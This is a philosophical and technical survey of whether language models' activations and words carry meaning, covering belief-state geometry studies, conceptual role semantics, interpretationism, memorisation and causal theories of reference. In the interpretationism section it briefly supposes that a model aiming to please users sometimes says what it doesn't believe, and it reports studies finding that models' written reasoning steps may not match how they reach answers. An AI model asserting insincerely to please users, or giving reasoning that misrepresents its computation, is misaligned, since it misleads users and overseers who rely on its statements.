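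The definition refers to the entire future, whereas training scores only the next token. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains why this matters, using a process that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. A predictor that joins the stream at an unknown point and sees "0, 1" knows that the next digit is the random one. If it sees "1, 0", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The best forecast gives the next digit a 0.5 chance of being 0 in both cases, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 0.25 chance of being 0 in the second. A predictor that treated the two pasts alike could still forecast the next digit as well as possible, but it would do worse on the one after.

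A recurrent network carries a single internal state from one token to the next. Shai and colleagues cite a corollary from Shalizi and Crutchfield's 2001 work which implies that such a network can predict optimally only if its state contains all the information from past tokens that is relevant to predicting future ones. The implication is less clear for a transformer, because attention lets it look back at the earlier tokens at every step and recompute what it needs. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a transformer's activations encode belief states.

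### Belief states inside small transformers

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 64 numbers per activation to predict the output of a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states. Each state makes a different one of three tokens most likely, and the process usually stays in the same state from one step to the next. A belief about which state the process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Plotting the ideal belief after every possible sequence of tokens produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They could calculate this pattern in advance, so they had a precise prediction to test.

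They fitted a linear map from the model's final-layer activations to the ideal beliefs, and the projected activations reproduced the fractal. The mean squared error was 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pattern appeared gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs to different sequences, the map sent every activation to the middle of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

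In Mess3, though, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, just as the forecast determines b in the coin example, so a model that encoded only its forecasts would pass this test. The researchers therefore trained a second model on a process that produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. This process has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token forecast. Distances between the beliefs decoded from the activations closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. For distances between next-token forecasts, R² was only 0.31. The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers.

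The second result matters more for the debate over "mere" prediction, because the model had kept distinctions that made no difference to the next token. But Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment didn't show that the model updates its beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. They also mention a network built by hand that solves the second task perfectly without encoding the beliefs in this linear form. A transformer doesn't need that encoding to predict well, so the fact that ordinary training produced it is an empirical finding.

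*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a transformer produces the encoding. Bayes' rule processes tokens one at a time, but a transformer's attention combines them in parallel. In a one-layer model trained on Mess3, the researchers found that attention starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, with smaller corrections for tokens further back. This produces a fractal that differs from the ideal one, which the second half of the layer then brings close to the ideal. The researchers could predict the attention weights and the intermediate shape from the equations, which makes it less likely that the final pattern was just something a linear map could find.

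A later experiment, in *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes into single tokens, with nothing in the data to reveal that there were five. A single belief covering every combination of hidden states would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10. The trained model's activations settled into about 10 dimensions, with a separate set of directions for each process. When the researchers made the processes interact, so that separate beliefs lost some information, models still learned separate beliefs first and improved on them only later.

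### Beliefs in larger models and in ordinary text

These models were tiny and were trained only on the output of hidden Markov models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six existing language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families without training them further. They prompted each model with sequences of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F ...", generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these for the study, so these are unlikely to have appeared in the language models' training data. Linear probes recovered the ideal beliefs from the activations with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99.

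The researchers also replaced the encoded belief at the last ten positions with a different one. The model's forecast moved towards what the new belief implied and away from what the actual sequence implied. Inserting an unrelated random belief did not move the forecast towards that target. This is evidence that the models use the encoding. But next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, so changing one usually changes the other. Balcells and colleagues say it is unresolved whether the extra information in the belief influences predictions further ahead. The models' output was also less impressive than the probe results. For most of the processes, Qwen3.5-9B, the main model tested, predicted about as well as a rule that looks only at the last three to five letters.

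Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used data closer to ordinary language. He had the model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while he nudged its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. The direction occasionally changed to one of its neighbours on the ring. He then trained a new, smaller model on the documents. The nudges affected the documents only through word choice, but a probe on the new model could identify the current direction 58% of the time. An ideal observer who knew the ring and Gemma's exact probabilities would identify it 76% of the time.

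The R² for the full belief state was 0.49. A control model, trained on text from nudges that jumped between the eight directions with no ring order, got 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the effects of each direction, and only a little from knowing which direction tends to follow which. Jerpelea found clearer evidence that the model had learned the ring by averaging the activations for each direction and trying all 2,520 ways of arranging the eight averages on a circle. The true order fitted best. For the control models, it fitted no better than a typical order.

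The evidence is weaker for ordinary text, where nobody knows the hidden states in advance. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the activations of Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that form a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. He found 13 candidates, and in five of them a point's position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did, on at least one of two sets of samples. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. Levinson also pushed the model's activations towards the corners and checked how the text changed. Only one of the five did well on this second test, and most of the other groups he tested this way scored no better than the random ones. He calls the evidence preliminary. The shapes also seem to concern grammatical person, syntactic role and similar properties, so even if they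 are belief states, their content may be linguistic.

### A theorem about concepts

The belief-state experiments start from a known process and look for its hidden states. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, instead try to prove that next-token prediction leads a model to encode the concepts behind text. They assume that text comes from a set of hidden concepts, each with a limited number of values, such as "sports" or "politics" for a topic. The concepts c generate both the context x and the next token y:

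p(x, y) = Σ p(x|c) p(y|c) p(c)

In other words, once the concepts are fixed, the wording of the context says nothing more about the next token. Their theorem then states that, approximately,

f(x) = A log p(c|x) + b

Here f(x) is the activation from which the model computes its scores for the next token, and log p(c|x) lists the logarithm of the probability of each possible combination of concept values, given the context. A is a fixed table of numbers, and b is a fixed list. So the final activation is a linear function of the logarithms of the probabilities an ideal reader would assign to those combinations.

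The result depends on several assumptions besides the model of text:

- The language model's probabilities equal the true ones, which supposes enough data, a flexible enough network and successful training.
- The vectors that the model uses to score different tokens vary enough to cover every direction in the space of activations.
- The context and the next token together leave almost no doubt about the concepts.
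- The tokens used to establish the required variety imply nearly the same things about the concepts when taken alone, and exchanging one for another in a given context barely changes the probabilities of the concepts.

Liu and colleagues call these conditions mild, but no actual model exactly meets the first, which is the one the loss decomposition describes. The third rules out many cases in which a belief state would be most useful. The coin process fails it, for example, because even a long run of 1s leaves about a 3% chance that the other coin produced the last 1.

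The theorem in *I Predict Therefore I Am* doesn't establish that all the probabilities can be recovered from the activation, although the paper's ICLR 2026 abstract implies this by calling the linear transformation invertible. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have more than a billion combinations of values, while an activation in a typical language model contains only thousands of numbers, so different sets of probabilities could produce the same activation.

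Since nobody can list all the concepts behind real text, Liu and colleagues tested one consequence of the theorem. They chose 27 concepts and, for each, pairs of words that differ only in that concept, as "king" and "queen" differ in gender. For each concept, they calculated the difference between the paired words' activations and trained a linear classifier to tell the words apart. In models from the Llama and Pythia families, each classifier lined up with the difference for its own concept much more than with the differences for other concepts. The theorem predicts this result, but one would also expect it if words that differ in gender occur in systematically different contexts, as Titus argued about Word2Vec.

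### Predictors that fall short of the optimum

These results describe an ideal predictor, and a trained model may come close to the ideal loss without working the same way internally. In the coin example, suppose that a predictor can't distinguish "1, 0" from "0, 1". The two histories are equally likely, so its best forecast after either one is about 0.49, when the right forecasts are 0.43 and 0.56. This raises its loss by less than 0.01 nats on average. Because the difference is so small, training pushes a model only weakly towards learning the order of the tosses, and a model with limited capacity may reduce its loss more by learning something else.

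Loss on new text falls predictably as developers add parameters and training data, but Gomes and Shyam caution that a model's loss is a poor guide to its other abilities, such as reasoning. A language model also cannot keep a complete belief state for a realistic source of text. Shai and colleagues point out that even a board game, where the belief state is the position on the board, has far more possible states than the model's activations have dimensions. A model must compress its beliefs, and researchers cannot yet derive from the theory of optimal prediction what it will discard.

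### Different causes, same data

Even a perfect predictor faces a further limit, because different hidden causes can produce exactly the same data. Suppose a factory has two machines, one that makes good parts 90% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time. A worker takes one part at a time, changes machines with probability 0.1 after each part, and records a 1 for every good part. These records have the same probabilities as the coin tosses. The data don't show whether they came from coins or machines, so a predictor trained on either stream would learn the same forecasts and could have the same activations.

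We cannot even infer from the stream that there are two hidden things. A computer could store the single number b, produce a 1 with probability 0.9b + 0.2(1 − b), and then update b by the two steps described earlier. It would generate the same stream with no coins and no switching. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate any given process. They answer that the process has a standard, minimal description in terms of the futures it allows, and they expect models to learn that description. This may explain why different networks trained on the same data arrive at the same geometry, but all the possible causes share that description, so it does not identify which of them produced the data.

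In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained ordinary networks on token sequences whose most compact description is a single quantum bit, while a classical description would need infinitely many hidden states. The networks' activations matched the beliefs an observer would have about that quantum bit. But the networks were ordinary software trained on ordinary tokens, and the paper calls the representations only "nominally" quantum. If the match alone made the activations represent a quantum bit, they would represent one even if no quantum system had helped produce the data. The mathematician Max Newman raised a related objection to the idea that structure alone can tell us about the world.

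A model can learn a hidden cause of a text that is not the text's subject. A human-written passage about Paris depends on facts about Paris, but also on the writer's mood, the conventions of travel writing and the format of the website, all of which help to predict the next word. In Jerpelea's experiment, the hidden variable was a setting inside another language model, and the documents never mentioned that setting.

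The mathematics also does not define when a belief state is mistaken. If the 0.2 coin gives several 1s in a row, an ideal predictor will assign a high probability to the wrong coin. As with the thermometer in sunlight, this is an error only if the state is supposed to indicate which coin is in use, and the loss function does not specify that purpose.

If the stream came from real coins, the predictor's state is causally linked to them, since it tends to change when the person switches coins. The same state in a predictor trained on the factory's records would be linked to machines instead. So if the state is about coins, that must depend on something beyond the probabilities, such as where the stream came from or what the predictor uses the state to do.

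## Meaning as role in reasoning and behaviour

Many philosophers think that what a state is about depends at least partly on how the system uses it, including which other states and behaviour it leads to.

The word "grandmother" illustrates the idea. People can't reliably pick out grandmothers by looking, but they share a set of inferences about them. If Ann is Bea's grandmother, then Ann is female and had a child who is Bea's parent. Someone who drew these inferences would know what the word means, even if they had never met a grandmother. They would not know what it means if they associated it with grey hair and knitting but saw no reason why a grandmother must have had a child.

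According to conceptual role semantics, words and thoughts get their meaning from their role in reasoning and behaviour. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, describes the view as extending the older idea that a word's meaning is its use in communication to include the use of a symbol inside a brain or a computer. Block explains that a thought's role includes what it would lead to in other circumstances as well as what it actually leads to. Most people have never considered whether a woman could be younger than her granddaughter, but they would deny it if asked, and that disposition is part of what they mean.

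### How far the roles reach

In Block's version, a role extends from perception through thought to action. Seeing drops on the window leads someone to think that it is raining. From that thought they conclude that the streets are wet, and because they also want to stay dry, they pick up an umbrella. Other versions count only the relations among concepts. Those relations account for most of the meaning of "grandmother" or "prime number", but little of the meaning of "red" would remain without perception.

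The choice matters for a text-only model because, as Millière and Buckner point out, such a model has neither the sensory inputs nor the behavioural outputs that Block required, at least in any straightforward sense. Tokens could be counted as its inputs and outputs, but then every role would begin and end in text. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) sets a similar requirement for inferentialism, the closely related view that rules of inference establish meaning. The sentence "this is a cat" has to connect what people see with what they say, and what they say with what they do next. By these standards, a base model could have at most part of the role of "cat". The versions limited to relations among concepts are the most favourable to language models.

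### What text can teach about roles

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) use conceptual roles to answer the octopus argument. They object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that reference determines meaning. People understand "justice" and "wit" without being able to point to either, and they understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine is possible. People can even reason that a king of San Francisco, if there were one, would live in the Presidio.

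Piantadosi and Hill think that reference also fails to determine the meaning of many concrete words. A country could make its postage stamps out of clear glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody who learned "postage stamp" considered all these cases, yet people can tell that they would count as stamps. These stamps all share a role, which is roughly that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

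These examples show that a word can be meaningful without a referent of its own, but not that a whole vocabulary could be meaningful with no connection to anything. The words in "perpetual motion machine" do apply to things, and a claim that a particular trial was unjust can be true or false even if nobody can point to justice. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others, much as colour is.

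They argue that prediction can teach roles because the relations between people's concepts affect what they write. Text is therefore evidence about those relations, just as the moon's movements are evidence about gravity. Once a model assigns a high probability to people putting stamps on letters so that the letters can be delivered, it has learned some of the role of "postage stamp".

Piantadosi and Hill cite a 1980 result by Packard and colleagues to show that limited data can reveal a more complex source. The result concerns dynamical systems, whose state changes over time according to fixed rules. A record of just one dimension is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system with several. For example, a pendulum's state consists of its position and velocity. A recording of position alone is enough to recover both, because plotting each position against the position a moment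 earlier separates the upswing from the downswing. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner could work out from text. But such reconstruction is only sometimes possible, and nobody has shown that text meets the conditions.

Another of their examples is AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data contained no zinc ions, but it often arranged the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. This shows that a network can infer something missing from its data. AlphaFold learned from the shapes of actual molecules, though, while a language model learns from what people have written about things.

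Piantadosi and Hill regard the question as empirical. They say nobody can tell which meanings a model has from its architecture, training data or objective, because none of these shows how its internal states are related. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

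### Association and inference

Language models learn from which words occur together, and it isn't obvious that this amounts to learning inferences. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) traces the vectors that models use for words to the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words found in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. "Grandmother" and "grandfather" occur in very similar contexts, but a record of which words occur in similar contexts doesn't contain the inference from "Ann is Bea's grandmother" to "Ann is not Bea's grandfather". Millière and Buckner say it is unclear whether the correlations that models learn amount to inferential roles or merely simulate them.

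Piantadosi and Hill reply that relations between sentences often mirror relations between thoughts, so a model that captures which sentences follow from which may also capture how thoughts follow from one another. On their account, a state in a network means the logical concept "and" only if it combines in the right way with the states for "true" and "false". A network whose states combined this way would do more than record which words appear near "and".

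This makes the objection testable. Millière and Buckner use the philosopher Nicholas Shea's distinction between computations that depend on particular contents and computations that don't. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on particular contents. Concluding *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" doesn't, because the step is the same whatever the sentences are about. Millière and Buckner report a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues which suggests that language models can form a general mechanism for syllogisms, but that what the models have learned about the subject can override it. If so, these models do infer, though unreliably.

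### Holism

If a word's meaning is its place in a network of inferences, a change anywhere in the network could change the meaning of every word in it. Training alters a model's weights with each batch of text, so on a strict reading the model would mean something slightly different by "water" each time. Two people who disagreed about water would also mean different things by the word, so it is hard to see how they could be disagreeing.

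Piantadosi and Hill's account of how concepts grow suggests that sharing a concept is a matter of degree. People had a concept of water long before they knew what it was made of. The discovery connected "water" to "hydrogen" and "oxygen", and even led people to revise what they applied the word to, but the word already had meaning. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but it shares other parts of the concept with people who do.

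Overlap explains how people can communicate despite small differences, but it doesn't determine which differences are mistakes. Suppose a model always concludes that a grandmother is retired. It might have a false belief about grandmothers or a slightly different concept that applies only to retired grandmothers, and its inferences are the same either way. This is Fodor's disjunction problem applied to inferences instead of causes.

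### Truth conditions

Piantadosi and Hill say that having the right relations among concepts lets someone determine what a word refers to. Someone who knows the role of "postage stamp" can recognise a new kind of stamp, but only if they can already recognise payments and letters. If every word in the network depends on other words in this way, the network is like Harnad's dictionary, which defines words only by other words.

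Even a perfect set of relations can fit more than one interpretation. Suppose a network has two states, A and B, and an operation that combines them. Combining A with A gives A, and any combination that includes B gives B.

| Combination | Result | If A is "true" and B is "false" | If A is "false" and B is "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with A | A | True *and* true is true | False *or* false is false |
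| A with B | B | True *and* false is false | False *or* true is true |
| B with B | B | False *and* false is false | True *or* true is true |

The operation means "and" on one reading and "or" on the other, and nothing in the pattern favours either. Adding a "not" that turns A into B and B into A doesn't help, because it fits both readings. But if the system asserts the sentences it marks with A and acts on them, that use makes A a better candidate for "true" than B.

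Defenders of conceptual roles can therefore extend the roles to perception and action, as Block does. They can also adopt a two-factor theory, in which roles supply one part of meaning and a separate relation to the world supplies reference. A text-only model might have that relation through the people who wrote its training text. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, similarly accept that internal structure may not be enough to explain truth conditions, since different sets of properties can share a structure, but they say it can be combined with other conditions. Relations among concepts may give a base model something that deserves to be called meaning, but they don't by themselves give it content about the world.

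### Correct and incorrect use

If a state's role is just whatever the state leads to, no inference can misuse it. Millière and Buckner raise this worry when they suggest that a model's correlations may lack the "normative force" of genuine inferential roles. People who misuse "grandmother" are wrong by the standards of other speakers, who can correct them.

A base model's training also applies a standard, but the standard is accurate prediction rather than good reasoning. If someone in a forum thread keeps making mistakes about probability, the most likely continuation may be another mistake, and a model that predicted the correct conclusion would then have a higher loss. Knowing the correct rule may help the model track how the writer departs from it, but training rewards that knowledge only where it improves the prediction.

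One reply is that the language community sets the standard. People don't set the standards for their own words either, and if a chatbot's sentences are in English, the standards of English apply to them. This is plausible for the sentences, but it is less clear how the community's standards would apply to activations inside the network, which no speaker has ever seen.

### Interpretationism

According to interpretationism, a view defended by the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it best explains its behaviour as a whole. Someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves without having seen the code, by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. The best interpretation makes sense of most of the system's behaviour, which allows the interpreter to identify some of its beliefs as false.

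Goldstein and Levinstein explain that this view defines beliefs and desires together. A system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. Internal states are not directly relevant. To have beliefs and desires, a language model must therefore be able to act in a wide enough range of ways, and its behaviour must be stable enough for goals to explain it.

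Goldstein and Levinstein argue that producing only text doesn't prevent a language model from acting or from having beliefs and desires, since a person who could act only by writing would still have them. They also note that some models control robots. They cite a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues in which chatbots played the Ultimatum Game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. After responding to offers, ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers when it later played the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this change with experience suggests that the models can use strategy in dealing with others.

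Agents built on language models provide better evidence. A coding agent divides a task into parts, edits several files, runs tests and tries something else when they fail. A natural explanation is that the agent believes a file contains a bug and wants the tests to pass. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the user sets the agent's goals, and that agents keep no lasting beliefs if each session starts afresh. Drawing on other work by Millière, they add that an agent's behaviour may come from several influences, including its training, its instructions and the wording of the request, rather than from a unified set of goals.

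Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires. Rewording a question slightly can make a model behave very differently. One response is that every conversation involves a new agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that the model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it doesn't believe. Both responses can be made to fit almost any behaviour. If an interpreter has to posit a new agent or a new lie whenever the output changes, attributing beliefs no longer helps to predict anything, which was the reason for attributing them. Goldstein and Levinstein call for experiments on whether a model's strategies stay the same when the prompt changes, and they leave the question of beliefs and desires open. They are much more confident that models have internal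 representations, but they base that claim on other theories.

The problem is worse for base models. A base model will continue both a geologist's lecture and a flat-earther's pamphlet. Each text may be easy to read as the work of someone with definite beliefs, but those beliefs belong to the supposed writer, and no single set of beliefs explains both outputs.

Millière and Buckner describe a more direct argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025). People reliably recognise when someone is answering a question, and they say that chatbots answer questions. Answering makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so anyone justified in saying that chatbots answer is also justified in attributing beliefs and intentions to them. A sceptic can reply that people also say a search engine answers their questions, but few would conclude that it has intentions.

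### Lookup tables

Interpretationism makes behaviour decisive, but two systems can behave alike for very different reasons. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a list of past observations, and EQUATION calculates ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. LOOK-UP gets 83% of a set of test questions right, while EQUATION gets 76% because its formula ignores air resistance. If understanding consists in test performance, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. But EQUATION may understand them better if performance is only evidence of understanding, because it represents how distance depends on time.

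Block devised Blockhead to argue against defining mental states by behaviour, an approach he associates, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, with thinkers who fear that psychology would otherwise be unscientific. Blockhead converses by looking up replies in a list of every sensible exchange up to a certain length, which its programmers have drawn up in advance. It would pass any conversational test within that length, yet all the intelligence in its replies seems to belong to the programmers. If so, behaviour alone cannot make a system intelligent, and a purely behavioural interpretationism is false.

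Behaviour may still be good evidence. If a conversation has 300 words, and there are only two sensible choices for each word, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible conversations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Blockhead would have to store them all, so nobody could build it, and a system that converses well on any topic must work in some other way.

### How much a model can memorise

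A trained network could still resemble a lookup table if it stored most of its training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a network can store by training small models on sequences of 64 tokens, each token chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each sequence contained 704 bits of information and no pattern to learn, so a model could predict it only from memory. As the number of sequences grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

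At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model this size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, almost 2,000 times as much. The storage estimate is an extrapolation, because they measured models with at most 20 million parameters. The estimated rate also depends on the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for facts, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 in a test with random labels. At these lower rates, the gap between what the model could store and the size of its training text would be even larger.

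Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text with duplicates removed. Predictions for unseen text started to improve only when there was more training text than the model could memorise. They then tested whether the models could complete a passage exactly from its first 32 tokens. Models with very small training sets completed every training passage. With large training sets, the success rate fell to nearly the same level as for passages the models had never seen, so those successes came from generalisation. Real training data, however, contains repeated passages, and Millière and Buckner note that models do memorise some text verbatim. They cite 2025 work by Padmakumar and colleagues for the claim that models also produce new text.

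All this rules out Blockhead as a model of how language models work, but it doesn't establish what they learn instead. Morris and colleagues use "generalisation" to mean information about whatever process produced the data, which could include grammar and stock phrases as well as facts about cities. Goldstein and Levinstein add that memorisation threatens representation only on theories that require reasoning or a general model, since a memorised fact can still carry information about the world.

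They cite a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues in which a small network went from memorising answers to using a rule. The task was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. At first the network got every training example right but did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got the new sums right too. It had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add them there, and it then lost what it had memorised.

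### Altered tasks

Researchers often test whether a model has learned a rule by altering a familiar task. The same test can provide evidence about a state's conceptual role, which includes what the state would lead to in other circumstances.

Goldstein and Levinstein mention the puzzle of Cheryl's birthday. Cheryl gives two friends a list of possible dates, then tells one of them the month and the other the day. Each works out her birthday partly from what the other says he doesn't know. The puzzle is so famous that a model could have read the solution many times, but that solution doesn't help if someone changes the dates. In studies from 2024 and 2025, GPT-4o and models of similar quality failed on simple variants. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and most of the failures on altered tasks that Millière and Buckner cite also come from studies published in 2023 and 2024. These results are good evidence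 that the models of that time relied on familiar wording, but they don't show how current models would do.

Such failures are also hard to interpret, because people make similar ones. In the Wason selection task, people decide which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. They do better when the rule is about under-age drinking than when it is about letters and numbers, although the logic is the same. People are also more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. In 2024 Lampinen and colleagues found the same tendencies in language models, which reasoned more accurately when the logical answer was also the believable one. Few would conclude from these errors that people can't reason, so a similar pattern in a model doesn't show that it can't make the relevant inferences.

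The intermediate steps that many newer models write out may not show whether they are reasoning, because the steps may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Millière and Buckner describe 2025 studies in which the validity of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was correct, and some models did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. The written steps are themselves behaviour that needs explaining. Kim and colleagues could distinguish a missing rule from an overridden one only because they examined the mechanism inside the model.

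## Reference passed on from human speakers

The relations among a model's words may not determine what those words refer to. But models learn most of their words from people who already use them to refer to things, and on an influential theory of names, someone who picks up a name from other people can use it to refer to the same thing they do.

### How a name keeps its referent

According to an older theory, usually traced to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. The philosopher Saul Kripke objected that people can refer to someone without knowing anything that is true only of that person. A man who has heard of Richard Feynman may know only that Feynman is a famous physicist. That description also fits Murray Gell-Mann, but when the man says "Feynman", he is still referring to Feynman.

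A speaker's description can even fit the wrong person. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a logic student called Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a sentence crediting him with proving in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this. When Luke texts a friend that Peano proved the result, he is wrong, because he is talking about Peano. On the description theory, Luke's word "Peano" would refer to Gödel, so he would be right.

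Kripke proposed that a name's history determines what it refers to. Someone names a thing by pointing to it or describing it, and other people pick up the name and pass it on. Later speakers refer to the thing because a chain of uses connects them to that first naming, or "baptism", even if they know nothing about the chain. Kripke regarded this causal-historical theory of reference as a sketch.

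Hilary Putnam applied similar reasoning to words for kinds of thing. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets believed the same things about what they called "water" and drew the same inferences. Yet people on Earth referred to H₂O and people on Twin Earth to XYZ, because those were the liquids in the history of each word. Putnam also pointed out that many people can't tell elms from beeches but still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they defer to people who can tell the difference.

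### From Feynman's parents to a chatbot

The history of a name in a language model's output might go like this:

1. A couple call their baby Richard Feynman and talk about him to their friends.
2. He becomes a physicist, and the name spreads to colleagues, students and readers, some of whom write about him online.
3. A developer copies their web pages into a training corpus.
4. Training on the corpus makes "Feynman" more probable after words such as "the physicist Richard".
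5. A user asks who invented a certain kind of diagram, and the model outputs "Richard Feynman".

Every step depends causally on the one before, and if the parents had chosen "Robert", the model would probably have produced that instead. Copying a web page doesn't stop its words from referring, so the doubtful step is training. During training, nobody hears the name and decides to use it, and a huge number of other sentences also shape the resulting weights.

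Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a name can keep its referent through training. They answer the argument from the input by saying that the strings in a corpus have histories that connect them to things, whether or not the model has access to those histories. Luke, for example, is mistaken about where "Peano" comes from, but his mistake doesn't change whom he refers to.

In their view, whether a model's word "Peano" refers to Peano depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community whose use of the name goes back to him. They think models' ordinary-looking use of language is evidence that they do belong, but they don't claim to have settled the question. They ask only whether a model's words refer, and leave aside the separate question of whether the model itself refers to anyone, as a person does when speaking.

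They end with Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" They suppose most people would say that Izzy has joined our speech community and can refer to Peano. The case is a good reply to the argument from the input, because Izzy has never perceived anything his words refer to, except perhaps the screen. It is less helpful for deciding whether models belong to the community, because Izzy is human and readers will assume he means something by his messages.

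### Does passing on a name require an intention?

Kripke added a condition that may exclude language models. Someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. If Kripke hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark, he is using it for the aardvark, even though it reached him through a chain of speakers that goes back to the emperor. Millière and Buckner report that Gary Ostertag objects to the externalist defence of models on this point, because it is unclear whether a model can form the intention Kripke required.

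Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish demanding versions of the condition from a modest one. Reference can't require speakers to intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs, because Luke would then be referring to Gödel. It also can't require them to think explicitly about reference and speech communities, because young children never do. The modest version requires only an implicit intention to use the word as one's community does. They leave open whether models have this intention, and they warn against expecting more of a model than of a child.

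*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about, but denies that this makes intentions unnecessary. Luke can intend to refer to Peano without knowing who Peano was. This is a fair criticism of any argument that infers from Luke's ignorance alone that intentions don't matter. The paper argues that models lack the right intentions and that their outputs therefore have no meaning, although people can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them.

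Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states and asks what purpose Kripke's condition serves. He separates learning a name from using it later. People use familiar names automatically, without intending each time to follow other people's usage, so a later use refers as long as the speaker doesn't intend to depart from that usage. A model without intentions meets this requirement trivially. When a speaker first learns a name, however, something must ensure that their future uses continue the earlier ones. In people, an intention usually ensures this, but Koch thinks a model's design can too, because developers build models to use words as the training texts use them.

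The design ensures that a model reproduces patterns of words, but it's less obvious that it ensures continuity of reference. A corpus contains "Napoleon" as the name of the emperor, of a pig in *Animal Farm* and perhaps of someone's aardvark. The model learns all these patterns in training, so something else has to determine which chain of reference a particular output belongs to. When a person says "Napoleon", it's natural to appeal to whom they had in mind. For a model, Koch has to appeal to something else, such as the surrounding text or the passages that made the output likely. He allows that a chatbot could take over a name from its user for the length of a conversation, which would cover the case where the aardvark's owner asks for advice about Napoleon's diet.

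Gareth Evans's version of the causal theory might handle this better. He held that a name refers to the main causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. If most of the information behind an output came from texts about the emperor, the name would refer to the emperor. Koch thinks his conclusion also holds on theories of this kind. But Evans was thinking of a speaker's beliefs, so applying his theory to a model means asking what information the model has, not just where its words came from.

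*Does ChatGPT refer?* (2025) denies that a model's names are connected to human chains of communication, but argues that its outputs have meaning, and can be true or false, because its designers intended it to answer questions with true sentences. This argument fits a chatbot better than a base model, whose training rewards likely text whether or not it is true.

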